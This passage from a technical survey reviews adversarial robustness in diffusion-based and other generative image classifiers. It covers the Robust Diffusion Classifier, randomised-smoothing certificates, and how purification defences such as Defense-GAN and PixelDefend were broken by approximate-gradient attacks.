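minimise E[w_t ‖ε_θ(x̂_t, t) − ε‖²] over x̂, subject to ‖x̂ − x‖_∞ ≤ η.

The Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC) modifies the input image before labeling it with the diffusion classifier. The modification raises a lower bound on log p(x) rather than on log p(x|y), and the network receives no label, because the correct one is unknown. It takes five gradient steps, each using one random noise level and one random noise sample, and may change each pixel value by at most η = 8/255. A smaller η leaves too much of the adversarial perturbation in place, while a larger one can turn the image into a member of another class.

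### One pass for all ten labels

To make RDC faster, Chen and colleagues changed the network's last layer so that one pass at each noise level predicts the noise under every label, regardless of the number of classes. This "multi-head" network reached only 60% accuracy when trained with the usual denoising objective, because all the labels shared the same internal features and their predictions were almost identical.

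Training the multi-head network directly to classify raised its test accuracy to 82.48%, but attacks reduced that accuracy to zero. The network also could no longer remove noise or generate images. The solution was to train it to copy the predictions of an ordinary diffusion model, which had learned each label separately.

The table shows results on 512 CIFAR-10 test images. The adversarially trained networks learned partly from images that a diffusion model had generated.

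| Classifier | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based classifier of 2021 | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 15.78 |
| JEM | 92.90% | 8.20% | 26.37% | 0.01 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.55% | 35.94% | 76.95% | 9.76 |
| RDC, ordinary diffusion network | 88.18% | 80.07% | 84.76% | 9.86 |
| RDC, multi-head network | 89.85% | 75.67% | 82.03% | 1.43 |
| Adversarial training for L-infinity | 93.36% | 70.90% | 69.73% | 0.01 |
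| Adversarial training for L2 | 95.90% | 53.32% | 84.77% | 0.01 |

The headline figure of 75.67% is for the multi-head version. Chen and colleagues describe its robustness as intact, but it scores 4.4 points below the slower version under L-infinity attacks. The multi-head version is also about 140 times slower than an adversarially trained network, and 3.5 points less accurate on clean images than the network trained against L-infinity attacks. But RDC does well under both kinds of perturbation without training on either.

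The table also gives a clearer figure for JEM, whose original tests left its robustness uncertain. Its accuracy was 8.20% under attack at the standard L-infinity limit, apparently without the refinement steps that had improved its results in 2019.

Results on other datasets come from even fewer images. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, RDC kept 53.12% accuracy, against 42.67% for the best adversarially trained network, but the margin of error at that sample size is nearly nine points. On 256 images from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, RDC scored 58.40% against 56.64%, a difference of four or five images.

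### How strong were the attacks?

RDC's reported lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is 4.77 points, or about 24 of the 512 images. Sampling error alone gives each accuracy a margin of nearly four points, although testing both classifiers on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The 75.67% figure may be an average over several runs, since it falls between the accuracies for 387 correct labels (75.59%) and 388 (75.78%).

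The quality of the gradients matters more. Chen and colleagues tested their classifier, RDC, with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and supplied it with RDC's gradients. Computing these exactly requires second derivatives, because each step RDC takes to raise the image's likelihood itself follows a gradient. With five steps this took too much memory, so the main attack used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs all five steps when computing the label, but computes the gradient as if they had returned the image unchanged.

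One test of the shortcut used a version of RDC with only one likelihood-raising step. Accuracy was 69.53% under attacks that used exact gradients and 69.92% under attacks that used the shortcut, a difference of two images. The shortcut is therefore adequate for one step, but its error could grow over five steps.

The one-step version of RDC, the only one attacked with exact gradients, scores 1.4 points below the adversarially trained network. RDC's lead over that network comes entirely from the four additional steps, which have not been tested with exact gradients.

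Two other adaptive attacks add little evidence. One searched for misclassified images with a low denoising error, which the likelihood-raising step might leave unchanged. It tried three weights for the denoising term, including zero, and succeeded if any of them fooled the classifier. Accuracy under this attack was 77.54%, higher than under the ordinary attack. With a weight of zero, the attack targets only the label, so trying two more weights should have made it stronger. It probably used fewer attack methods than the ordinary attack.

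The other attack was designed to make an image's class scores match those of a genuine image from another class, a method related to the one that broke deep Bayes in 2020. RDC's accuracy under this attack was 90.04%, slightly above its clean accuracy of 89.85%. The attack therefore had no measurable effect, and the result gives very little information about the defence.

The same doubt applies to a test in which the attacker shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. The diffusion classifier alone had the same accuracy with and without this attack, 93.55%. The four networks adversarially trained against L-infinity or L2 changes fell to about 5% or less, while a fifth, trained with a variant called perceptual adversarial training, kept 39.65%. RDC leads by more than 30 points in Chen and colleagues' average over three threats, but most of that lead comes from this test, in which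 the attack may not have worked on diffusion classifiers.

There is some good evidence against gradient masking. Repeated gradients for the same image pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 98%, and had about the same magnitude as those of adversarially trained networks. Averaging the gradient over five or ten random draws made no difference in a test on 64 images. The attacks also defeated the multi-head network trained only to classify, so the architecture and its random noise are not enough to stop them.

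### Why did the results differ from those of 2021?

The diffusion classifier without the likelihood-raising step gives the fairest comparison with the score-based classifier of 2021, because it has no extra defence and an attacker can compute its gradients in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was still 35.94% under L-infinity attacks and 76.95% under L2 attacks, while the older classifier's was zero. Something other than the likelihood-raising step must therefore explain part of the difference.

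Averaging over noise is a plausible cause. If both models were perfect and the errors had the correct weights, the two methods would give essentially the same likelihood. With imperfect models, the exact calculation follows a single path from the image, so a small flaw in the model near that path can change the result. The diffusion classifier averages over many noisy copies, most of which the flaw doesn't affect.

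Averaging the score over noise reduces how much an attacker can gain from a narrow drop in the error. Suppose that, in one dimension, the error under a wrong label drops by 10 nats within an interval 0.01 wide. An attacker who moves the input into that interval gains the full 10 nats if the score is measured at a single point, but at most about 0.08 nats if it is averaged over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. Later work used this kind of smoothing to prove robustness for some diffusion classifiers.

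Chen and colleagues' experiment with fewer noise levels supports this explanation. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but robust accuracy fell significantly. Fewer levels also make the score and its gradient noisier, so measured robustness should have risen if noisy gradients had been protecting the classifier.

Averaging also helps explain the large difference between the L2 and L-infinity results. How well Gaussian noise hides a small change depends on the change's L2 length. The L2 test allowed changes of length up to 0.5, while an L-infinity change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times as much.

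Visual autoregressive models, which turn an image into discrete tokens and predict them from coarse to fine, can also be used as generative classifiers. They give the exact likelihood of the tokens in one pass per label, but that likelihood can be unstable. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) found that adding slight noise to an image's internal representation changed 69% of the tokens, although the resulting picture looked almost the same. Averaging the likelihood over ten noisy versions raised accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 83.30% to 88.26%. The noise was random and not an attack, but the result shows the same benefit from averaging.

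However, the networks, their training and the weights given to each noise level also differed from those in 2021. Equal weights emphasize fine detail less than the exact bound does, which might by itself make the score harder to manipulate. A direct test would compute both scores with one network and attack each.

Training the network to denoise also seems necessary for robustness. The multi-head network trained only to classify had none, even though it used the same noisy inputs and averaging rule.

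The likelihood-raising step accounts for most of the remaining L-infinity accuracy. One such step raised it from 35.94% to 69.53%, with the second figure measured using exact gradients. The full five-step version with the multi-head network raised L2 accuracy by only about five points.

It is less clear why the step works. Chen and colleagues also placed it in front of an ordinary network. When the step used one random noise level at a time, the network's accuracy was 71.68%. When it averaged over all noise levels, which should follow the likelihood more accurately, accuracy was only 2.34%. They suggest that the randomness smooths the classifier's response. It could also make the attack less effective. Randomness mattered much less with the diffusion classifier, which still reached 73.24% with the averaged version.

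Some of the reported robustness may be due to weak attacks, because similar defences have lost much of their reported accuracy when other researchers tested them with stronger ones. DiffPure, a purification method that also uses a diffusion model, had an originally reported accuracy of 71.29% under L-infinity attacks. Chen and colleagues reduced this to 44.53% using exact gradients, and *ADBM* (2024) reports a similar 45.83% under an attack with full gradients and repeated random draws.

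The evidence suggests that the change between 2021 and 2023 was partly real. Averaging over noise probably explains the good L2 results, and the test with exact gradients supports the one-step version fairly strongly under L-infinity attacks. The claim that RDC beats adversarial training has much weaker support.

### Variants and later tests

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) adapts the approach by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on adversarially altered images with their correct labels. To save memory, it trains only a small set of added weights. The classifier's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.81% under L-infinity attacks and 86.05% under L2 attacks, both with a limit of 0.05.

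The limit of 0.05 is larger than usual for L-infinity, at about 13/255, but only a tenth of the usual 0.5 for L2. At the original size of a CIFAR-10 image, the L-infinity limit allows changes with an L2 length of up to 2.8, or 55 times the L2 limit. Allowing changes so much larger should probably reduce the classifier's accuracy by more than three points, so the L-infinity attack may have missed many adversarial inputs.

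The paper's explanation for the robustness is also doubtful. According to the paper, the classifier is robust because it compares errors under different labels and does not depend on their absolute size. But every classifier compares scores across labels, including classifiers that are easy to fool.

*Efficient Image-to-Image Diffusion Classifier for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reduces the computation required by changing the model's task. Its diffusion model turns the input into an image that stands for a label instead of generating a realistic picture, and its training includes a classification loss. This moves it away from classification by synthesis, because the model no longer has to reconstruct the input.

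*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) describes a related method, which trains ordinary classification layers on the internal features of a fixed diffusion model, without adversarial training. One version had a reported robust accuracy of 46.0%. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) attacked that version with gradients averaged over the model's random noise, and its accuracy fell to 17.3%. They also fixed the noise and trained a simple classifier on diffusion features. It withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was not competitive with adversarial training.

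This shows that features from a diffusion model are not enough to make a classifier robust, and that accuracy measured with a standard attack can be almost 30 points too high when the classifier is randomized. It does not refute RDC, which compares denoising errors and whose gradients are much less random.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent attack on the full, five-step RDC or a strong adversarial test of an autoregressive image classifier. One reason may be the computation required. Another is that RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust classifiers, excludes defences that use randomness or optimisation when labelling an image, as Huang and colleagues explain. RDC uses both, so it does not get the regular scrutiny that leading adversarially trained networks do.

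### Unfamiliar images and misleading cues

Much of the other evidence in favour of diffusion classifiers concerns distribution shift, in which the test images differ from the training images but nobody has altered them to cause errors. Li and colleagues tested their classifier on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 mislabelled them. It scored 30.2%, against 20.8% for the best discriminative network, but had no advantage on two other shifted datasets. They noted that ImageNet-A may favour a generative classifier because such a classifier makes different mistakes from the network used to select the images.

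*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* tests the idea more broadly. A shortcut is a cue that usually accompanies a label without defining it, such as water behind a seabird. Once a discriminative classifier can label most training images from the background, its loss is low, so further training teaches it little more about the bird. A generative classifier must also model the bird, because its objective covers the whole image.

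Li and colleagues trained all the models from scratch and chose their settings without using information about the shift. They used diffusion classifiers for images and an autoregressive model for text. The table gives accuracy on the group of examples with the worst results, except for Camelyon17, where it gives accuracy on slides from a new hospital. The discriminative column shows the best result from several methods, including some designed to prevent shortcuts.

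| Benchmark | Material | Generative | Best discriminative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Birds on land or water backgrounds | 79.4% | 32.9% |
| CelebA | Faces, with hair colour as the label | 69.4% | 68.9% |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue slides | 90.8% | 78.3% |
| FMoW | Satellite images | 35.8% | 31.8% |
| CivilComments | Online comments | 61.4% | 58.1% |

The generative classifier's advantage is very large on Waterbirds, substantial on Camelyon17, and negligible on CelebA. On CivilComments, the generative classifier did better on the worst group but had only 79.8% accuracy on ordinary test data, compared with 90.6% for standard training.

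None of these experiments involved an attack. They support the argument that a generative classifier has to account for the whole input, but a classifier can ignore a misleading background and still be vulnerable to a small change in the image's pixels. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that robustness to attacks does not carry over to distribution shift, and there is no good reason to assume that robustness to distribution shift carries over to attacks.

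The benefits may also depend on the kind of generative model. On sketches of ImageNet objects, Chen, Inouye and Gao measured 53.7% accuracy for a diffusion classifier and 34.0% for their best autoregressive one, although the two were within a point of each other on ordinary photographs. They concluded that the advantage on sketches probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from generative training in general. The diffusion classifier needed 89 times as much computation. Their result is compatible with the good results for autoregressive models on text, because recognising a sketch and avoiding a misleading cue are different problems.

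Diffusion models still do not reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs by their likelihood. Chen and colleagues tried to separate normal CIFAR-10 images from corrupted ones using the ELBO and the likelihood. Both scores detected blur and Gaussian noise but worked poorly on fog and frost. Fog lowers an image's contrast, and earlier density models had also given low-contrast images unusually high likelihoods.

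### Errors like those of people

Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos found in 2023 that generative classifiers built from text-to-image diffusion models tend to rely on shape, as people do, and make errors similar to human ones, according to Chen, Inouye and Gao.

The usual measure of such similarity is error consistency, the extent to which two observers fail on the same images more often than expected by chance. If each is right on 80% of images and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of images (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the actual figure is 84%, halfway between 68% and perfect agreement at 100%, their error consistency is 0.5.

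A high value suggests that a classifier tends to misclassify the same images as people. It does not measure resistance to attack, because the images were not optimised against the classifier. The cause of the more human-like errors is also uncertain. Li and colleagues point out that the large models in these comparisons were trained on much more data than ordinary classifiers, and that learning to remove noise may itself make a model less sensitive to changes in its input. Either could explain the errors without any contribution from Bayes' rule.

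## 2022 to 2026: proven robustness from added noise

Stronger attacks sharply lowered the measured robustness of deep Bayes and DiffPure, and could do the same to RDC. No attack can overturn a correctly proven certified radius. Most certificates for diffusion models build on randomised smoothing. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the standard guarantee for this method.

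### A majority vote over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To label an image, g makes many copies, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and returns the label that f gives most often. Suppose f gives the winning label to a share p_A of the noisy copies and gives no other label to more than a share p_B. Then g's label cannot change under any perturbation with an L2 size below

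R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32.

The proof looks for the worst classifier that fits the votes. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to 90% of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes after the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share of correct votes falls to

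Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a shift of 0.2 lowers the share from 90% to 68%, and a shift of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, a tie. Every other classifier keeps at least as many votes, so the proof holds for any f. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so the usual procedure labels 100,000 noisy copies of the image and uses a cautious lower estimate of p_A. This leaves at most a 0.1% chance per image that the radius is too large. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius the procedure can certify is about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25, even if every copy gets the same label. A larger σ raises this limit, but the added noise hides more of the image.

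In practice, an attacker who stays inside the guaranteed radius can still make the vote so close that a program sampling a limited number of copies may decline to answer.

### Removing the noise before classification

An ordinary network trained on clean images labels noisy ones badly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images, and certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. Denoised smoothing instead puts a noise-removing model in front of an existing classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model for this step. They found the level t at which the diffusion model's training noise matches σ,

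σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t,

rescaled the noisy copy to fit, and ran the model once to estimate the clean image. An ordinary classifier then labelled the estimate.

They used a single pass because it gives a blurry image that is mostly faithful to the original. The usual many-step generation adds fresh noise at each step and fills in details that weren't in the original, so the result looks sharper but may show a different object.

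This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 to 71.1%, from 57% for the best earlier method. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with a correct label and a certified radius of at least the stated size. At radius 3, which needs much more noise, the method certified only 13.1%, against 23.4% for the best earlier one. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model sometimes adds features of another class.

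### Why averaging over noise limits the scores

In denoised smoothing, a discriminative network still assigns the label. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked what one can prove about a diffusion classifier itself. Several of them had also developed RDC.

At one noise level σ, and in terms of the model's estimate h of the clean image, a diffusion classifier's denoising error for label y is

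L_y(x) = E[‖h(x + σε, y) − x‖²] / D,

where D is the number of pixel values (3,072 for CIFAR-10).

L_y changes gradually with x, even if the network h's output changes sharply with small changes in its input, because L_y averages the network's outputs over a Gaussian cloud centred on x. When x moves a little, the output at each point of the cloud stays the same, and only that point's weight in the average changes, which it does gradually. For any quantity between 0 and 1, the average over the cloud changes by at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.40/σ, per unit of L2 distance. The squared error per pixel value is such a quantity if the pixel values and the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1. The image x also appears directly in the formula, which adds at most 2/√D, or 0.036, to this limit. At σ = 0.5 the error can therefore change by at most about 0.83 per unit of distance, a limit known as a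 Lipschitz constant.

Chen and colleagues' theorem extends this to a weighted average over noise levels. For a single level, its constant is (√(2/π) + 2/√D)/σ. The first term is twice as large as it needs to be, and the second should not be divided by σ. The argument is sound, but the theorem needs a correction at very high noise levels, because the excess in the first term offsets the error in the second only up to a σ of about 12.

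This supports the earlier explanation of why diffusion classifiers did better under attack than the score-based classifier of 2021, whose likelihood had no comparable limit. However, the bound is extremely weak as a certificate. It guarantees a label only against perturbations smaller than the gap in error between the two best labels divided by twice the maximum rate of change. If the error per pixel value is 0.0100 under the correct label and 0.0104 under the runner-up, the guarantee covers perturbations up to 0.0004/(2 × 0.83), or about 0.00024. The guarantee is this small because the bound allows the error to range from 0 to 1, while the real differences between labels are a tiny part of that range.

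Chen and colleagues measured an average certified radius of 0.0002 for the original diffusion classifier on CIFAR-10. The smallest change to a stored image, one step in one colour value, has an L2 size of 1/255, or 0.0039. That is about 20 times larger than the average radius, so a typical certificate covers no change that an attacker could save to an ordinary image file.

Giving low noise levels less weight increases the proven radius, because those levels permit the fastest changes. The average radius was 0.009 with equal weights and 0.156 when all noise levels up to 0.5 were ignored. The paper's main text reports only the 0.156, which is for the modified classifier. The researchers warn that this version may be no more robust in practice, since it uses only very noisy images. Even if the classifier were completely confident in every label, their bound could not exceed about 0.39.

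### Diffusion classifiers for noisy images

Randomised smoothing gives larger radii because it counts the top label for each noisy copy as one vote, regardless of the margin. If the correct label wins by 0.0004 in 99% of noisy copies, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.58. But each vote requires a diffusion classifier that can label a noisy image, and Chen and colleagues built two such classifiers.

The Exact Posterior Noised Diffusion Classifier (EPNDC) estimates how likely the noisy image itself is under each label. It adds more noise to the image, and the model predicts one small denoising step for each label. The classifier can calculate the correct step with a formula because it has the image from before the extra noise was added. It chooses the label whose predicted steps are closest to the correct ones.

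The Approximated Posterior version (APNDC) first runs the diffusion model once, without a label, to estimate the clean image. It then adds more noise to the input, denoises the result under each label, and picks the label whose outputs agree best with that estimate. This has almost the same effect as averaging many EPNDC scores and requires one extra network pass. With 100 noise levels, APNDC certified 80.7% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.25 and 50.8% at radius 0.75, compared with 77.4% and 35.7% for EPNDC.

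The table compares the best version of APNDC, which uses 1,000 noise levels, with other smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10. The second row comes from *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), which added adversarial training to smoothing. The two denoising rows show Carlini and colleagues' results after they fine-tuned the ordinary classifier on denoised images.

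| Smoothed classifier | Extra training data | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | No | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Ordinary network, adversarial training | Yes | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% |
| Diffusion denoiser, then Wide-ResNet | No | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| Diffusion denoiser, then vision transformer | Yes | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| APNDC | No | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

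Chen and colleagues claim a lead of 5.6 points at radius 0.25 over the previous best method, but their comparison is too favourable. It lists 73.8% for the method of Carlini and colleagues, who reported 76.7% without fine-tuning and 79.3% with it. It also omits the 81% that an ordinary network reached in 2019 with extra data. Against that figure the lead is about one point, well within the sampling error of a test on 512 images. At radius 0.5 the lead is about five points and probably real, and APNDC achieved it without extra data. APNDC also used only 10,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth of the usual number, which tends to lower the certified radii.

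Certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes 100 million network passes (10,000 copies × 1,000 noise levels × 10 labels). The paper's text gives a billion, which does not match its formula. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 images a second with a diffusion model of similar size followed by a classifier. At that speed, 100 million passes would take about 34 hours, compared with two minutes for their certificate. On a 64 by 64 pixel version of ImageNet, APNDC certified 46.3% of images at radius 0.25, against 37.5% for the best other method tested, but it took about 28 hours per image even after discarding unlikely classes early. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits are mainly theoretical.

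These certificates apply to the majority vote of APNDC, not to the plain diffusion classifier or RDC, whose measured robustness remains unproved. Chen and colleagues still recommend the plain diffusion classifier for practical use. They expect it to be more robust because it also uses images with little noise.

### What an L2 radius means for each pixel

Much of the evidence on diffusion classifiers concerns L-infinity attacks, and L2 certificates guarantee little against those. Changing each of D pixel values by ε produces a total change of L2 size ε√D. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.4, so an L2 radius R guarantees safety only against L-infinity changes of up to R/55.4. The radius of 0.32 in the first example covers changes of up to about 1.5/255. The usual test allows changes of up to 8/255, and covering those would require an L2 radius of about 1.74.

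The largest radius in the table, 1.0, corresponds to 4.6/255, and APNDC certifies only 38.2% of images at that radius. Certifying a radius of 1.74 would take much more noise. At σ = 1, Carlini and colleagues' method, without fine-tuning, labelled only 49.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly before any attack.

A different kind of noise would not solve this. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise able to certify robustness to L-infinity changes of size ε for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows like ε√D at almost every pixel, where D is the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and ε = 8/255, ε√D is about 12 times the full range from black to white. According to *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020),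 Gaussian noise is already close to the best choice in how its guarantee scales with D.

Both results concern guarantees that must hold for every base classifier. A proof that used specific facts about a generative model might give a stronger guarantee. The distance bound for ABS, for example, depended on which images the decoders could produce. Chen and colleagues show that knowing a limit on how fast the base classifier's outputs change would enlarge the smoothing radius, but they found no closed formula for the gain and did not use it in their certificates.

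### Does the guarantee come from the generative model?

The guarantee comes from the noise. The smoothing theorem holds for any classifier, and the Lipschitz argument requires only bounded outputs averaged over Gaussian noise, so it would hold even for an untrained network. Even a useless classifier can have a large certified radius. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) points out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is certifiably robust at every radius. On CIFAR-10, one that always answers "cat" would have 10% certified accuracy at any perturbation size.

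The generative model affects how often the noisy copies get the correct label, and diffusion training helps. Carlini and colleagues trained one denoiser only on noise with σ = 0.5 and another on the full range of noise levels normally used to train a diffusion model. When images with σ = 0.5 noise were cleaned by the first denoiser, an ordinary classifier labelled 60.1% of them correctly, compared with 72.3% for the second.

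The benefit of using a generative model to assign the label is less clear. Chen and colleagues also tried removing the noise with a diffusion model and then applying the standard diffusion classifier. This method certified 68.8% of images at radius 0.25, compared with 76.7% for a denoiser followed by a fine-tuned Wide-ResNet. APNDC's better results therefore depend on how it handles noisy images as well as on its use of a generative model to assign the label.

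The successful versions also depart from strict Bayesian classification. When Chen and colleagues weighted the noise levels according to the likelihood bound, the standard diffusion classifier labelled 44.53% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With the weights used in the model's training, it labelled 94.92% correctly.

### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly improved denoised smoothing that uses an ordinary classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains that classifier to withstand the denoiser's mistakes. It reports CIFAR-10 gains of 2.7 points at radius 0.75 and 3.8 points at radius 1.0, and claims the best results at both. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows how to certify a many-step denoising process that adapts to the input. It treats each step as releasing a limited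 amount of information about the image and adds up the limits. The method improved both certified and ordinary accuracy on ImageNet under L2 perturbations.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing. The method calculates the effect of the noise on a locally linear approximation of the network, which raises the question of how closely that approximation matches the real network.

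*LipNeXt* (2026) gives deterministic certificates without using random noise. It uses networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, and scales them to as many as a billion parameters. The paper argues that smoothing is unsuitable where security is critical, because even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high and lowering that chance takes still more noisy copies. APNDC has both problems, and it needs far more computation because each vote requires comparing all the labels at many noise levels.

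## 2018 to 2026: generative models as aids to an ordinary classifier

In denoised smoothing, a generative model cleans the image and an ordinary network labels it. Purification does the same, but without the majority vote and the proof of robustness. Generative models can also supply extra images for adversarial training. A discriminative network still assigns the label in all three methods, so they show how much of the benefit of a generative model is available without classification by synthesis.

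### Defense-GAN

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, took the search from the 2017 classifier by synthesis and used it for a different purpose. They trained one GAN on all the digits together, without labels. For a new image x, gradient descent looks for the latent vector z* that minimises

‖G(z) − x‖².

An ordinary classifier then labels G(z*) in place of x. A well-trained generator should reproduce a clean image almost exactly. Given an adversarial image, it should reproduce the digit without the perturbation, because it was trained only on clean images.

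In the main tests, the search took 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points. With 100 steps, one classifier labelled 70% of clean digits correctly from one starting point and 99.7% from 20. More steps are not always better. Under an attack transferred from another network, accuracy rose to 93% at 400 steps but fell to 91% at 1,600, because a long search begins to reproduce the perturbation as well.

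Defense-GAN's results on MNIST looked excellent. It raised one network's accuracy from 21.7% to 98.8% under the fast gradient sign method at L-infinity size 0.3, and from 14.1% to 98.9% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. Samangouei and colleagues noted that an attacker would have to compute gradients through every step of the search, and considered this difficulty a strength of the method.

In the paper's own tables, accuracy was lower against an attacker with no access to the network than against one with full access, which is one of the standard signs of gradient masking. The same network with the same settings kept only 91% to 93% accuracy when the attacker computed the perturbation on a substitute. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the gap was much larger, with 88% accuracy against an attacker with full access and 48% to 59% against one without.

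### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues built their purifier on the PixelCNN that had given adversarial images such low likelihoods. PixelDefend looks for a more likely image close to the input:

maximise p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖_∞ ≤ ε_defend.

Nobody can find the most likely image within the limit exactly for a PixelCNN, and a standard gradient-based optimiser usually lowered the likelihood. The method therefore goes through the image one colour value at a time, in the order the PixelCNN predicts them. It replaces each value with the most likely one within 16 steps of the original, given the values already changed. If the original value is 120, the new value can be anything from 104 to 136. The method never revisits a value, so the result only approximates the most likely image within the limit. A smaller limit may leave the perturbation in place, while a very large one would turn every input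 into the same highly probable picture.

PixelDefend processed 3.6 CIFAR-10 images a second. Against attacks that changed each colour value by up to 8 levels, it raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 46%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. A variant of PixelDefend combined with a network trained on single-step attacks reached 70% under attack. The best network in the comparison without purification was trained on multi-step attacks and reached 32%.

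All these attacks targeted only the classifier. Song and colleagues gave three reasons to expect that attacks on the whole system would fail. First, when they tried to compute gradients through the purification, the gradients vanished, and ten hours of computation produced 100 images that did not fool the system. Second, the likelihood itself was hard to optimise by gradient. Third, the PixelCNN and the classifier were trained separately, so there is no particular reason for the PixelCNN to assign a high likelihood to an image altered to mislead the classifier. Only the third reason concerns whether adversarial images exist. It suggests that they should be rarer, but does not show that there are none nearby.

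### How the two defences failed

Athalye and colleagues attacked both systems with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the shortcut that Chen and colleagues later used to test their Robust Diffusion Classifier (RDC). If g is the purifier and f the classifier, then g(x) is close to x by design, so

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

Each step points in a slightly wrong direction, but the attack still makes progress over many steps. It must run the real purifier to compute g(x). When the researchers approximated g(x) as well, the attack on PixelDefend did not work at all.

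BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 46% to 9%. Placing PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained network did not raise robustness above the 47% that the network achieved alone.

Defense-GAN did better, with 55% accuracy on MNIST against perturbations with an L2 size of up to about 4 (converted from the paper's per-pixel units). The ABS classifier of 2018 lost half its accuracy at 2.3. But the 55% is only an upper bound, and the shortcut is a poor guide to a search that can jump from one local minimum to another, so these figures don't show that Defense-GAN is more robust than ABS.

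A second experiment avoided the search. Athalye and colleagues looked directly for images that the generator can produce and the classifier mislabels:

minimise ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where ℓ is low when the classifier gives a wrong label and c sets its weight. The gradient now passes through the generator only once, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. The attack succeeded on every image, with a mean L2 size of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the same kind of classifier without a defence. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, and the classifier would then mislabel it. Defense-GAN as actually built resists many of these images only because its search fails to find them again. Its remaining accuracy therefore depends partly on a fault in the method.

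### Why the classifier stays exposed

At best, purification ensures that the classifier receives an image to which the generative model assigns high probability. The classifier can still misclassify some of these images, as Gilmer and colleagues had shown with their two spheres, where an attacker found errors without leaving the data manifold.

Purification makes attacks harder. Restricting the attack to images that the generator can produce raised the perturbation needed by a factor of 1.46. For ABS, the median successful L2 attack was about twice as large as for an ordinary network (2.3 against 1.1). The comparison is rough because the two ratios come from different tests and the attacks on ABS had no exact gradients. ABS plausibly gains more because an image has to move towards something that another digit's model can generate before it fools ABS. An image can fool Defense-GAN just by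 crossing the boundary of a discriminative network somewhere among the generated images, and it may still look like the original digit.

Andrew Ilyas and co-authors developed nearly the same defence independently, found the same weakness, and added adversarial training to reduce it. Athalye and colleagues did not test that version.

### Purification with diffusion models

Weili Nie and co-authors revived purification in 2022 with DiffPure. It adds a moderate amount of Gaussian noise to the input, runs a diffusion model's many-step denoising process from that noise level, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the denoising then restores the image.

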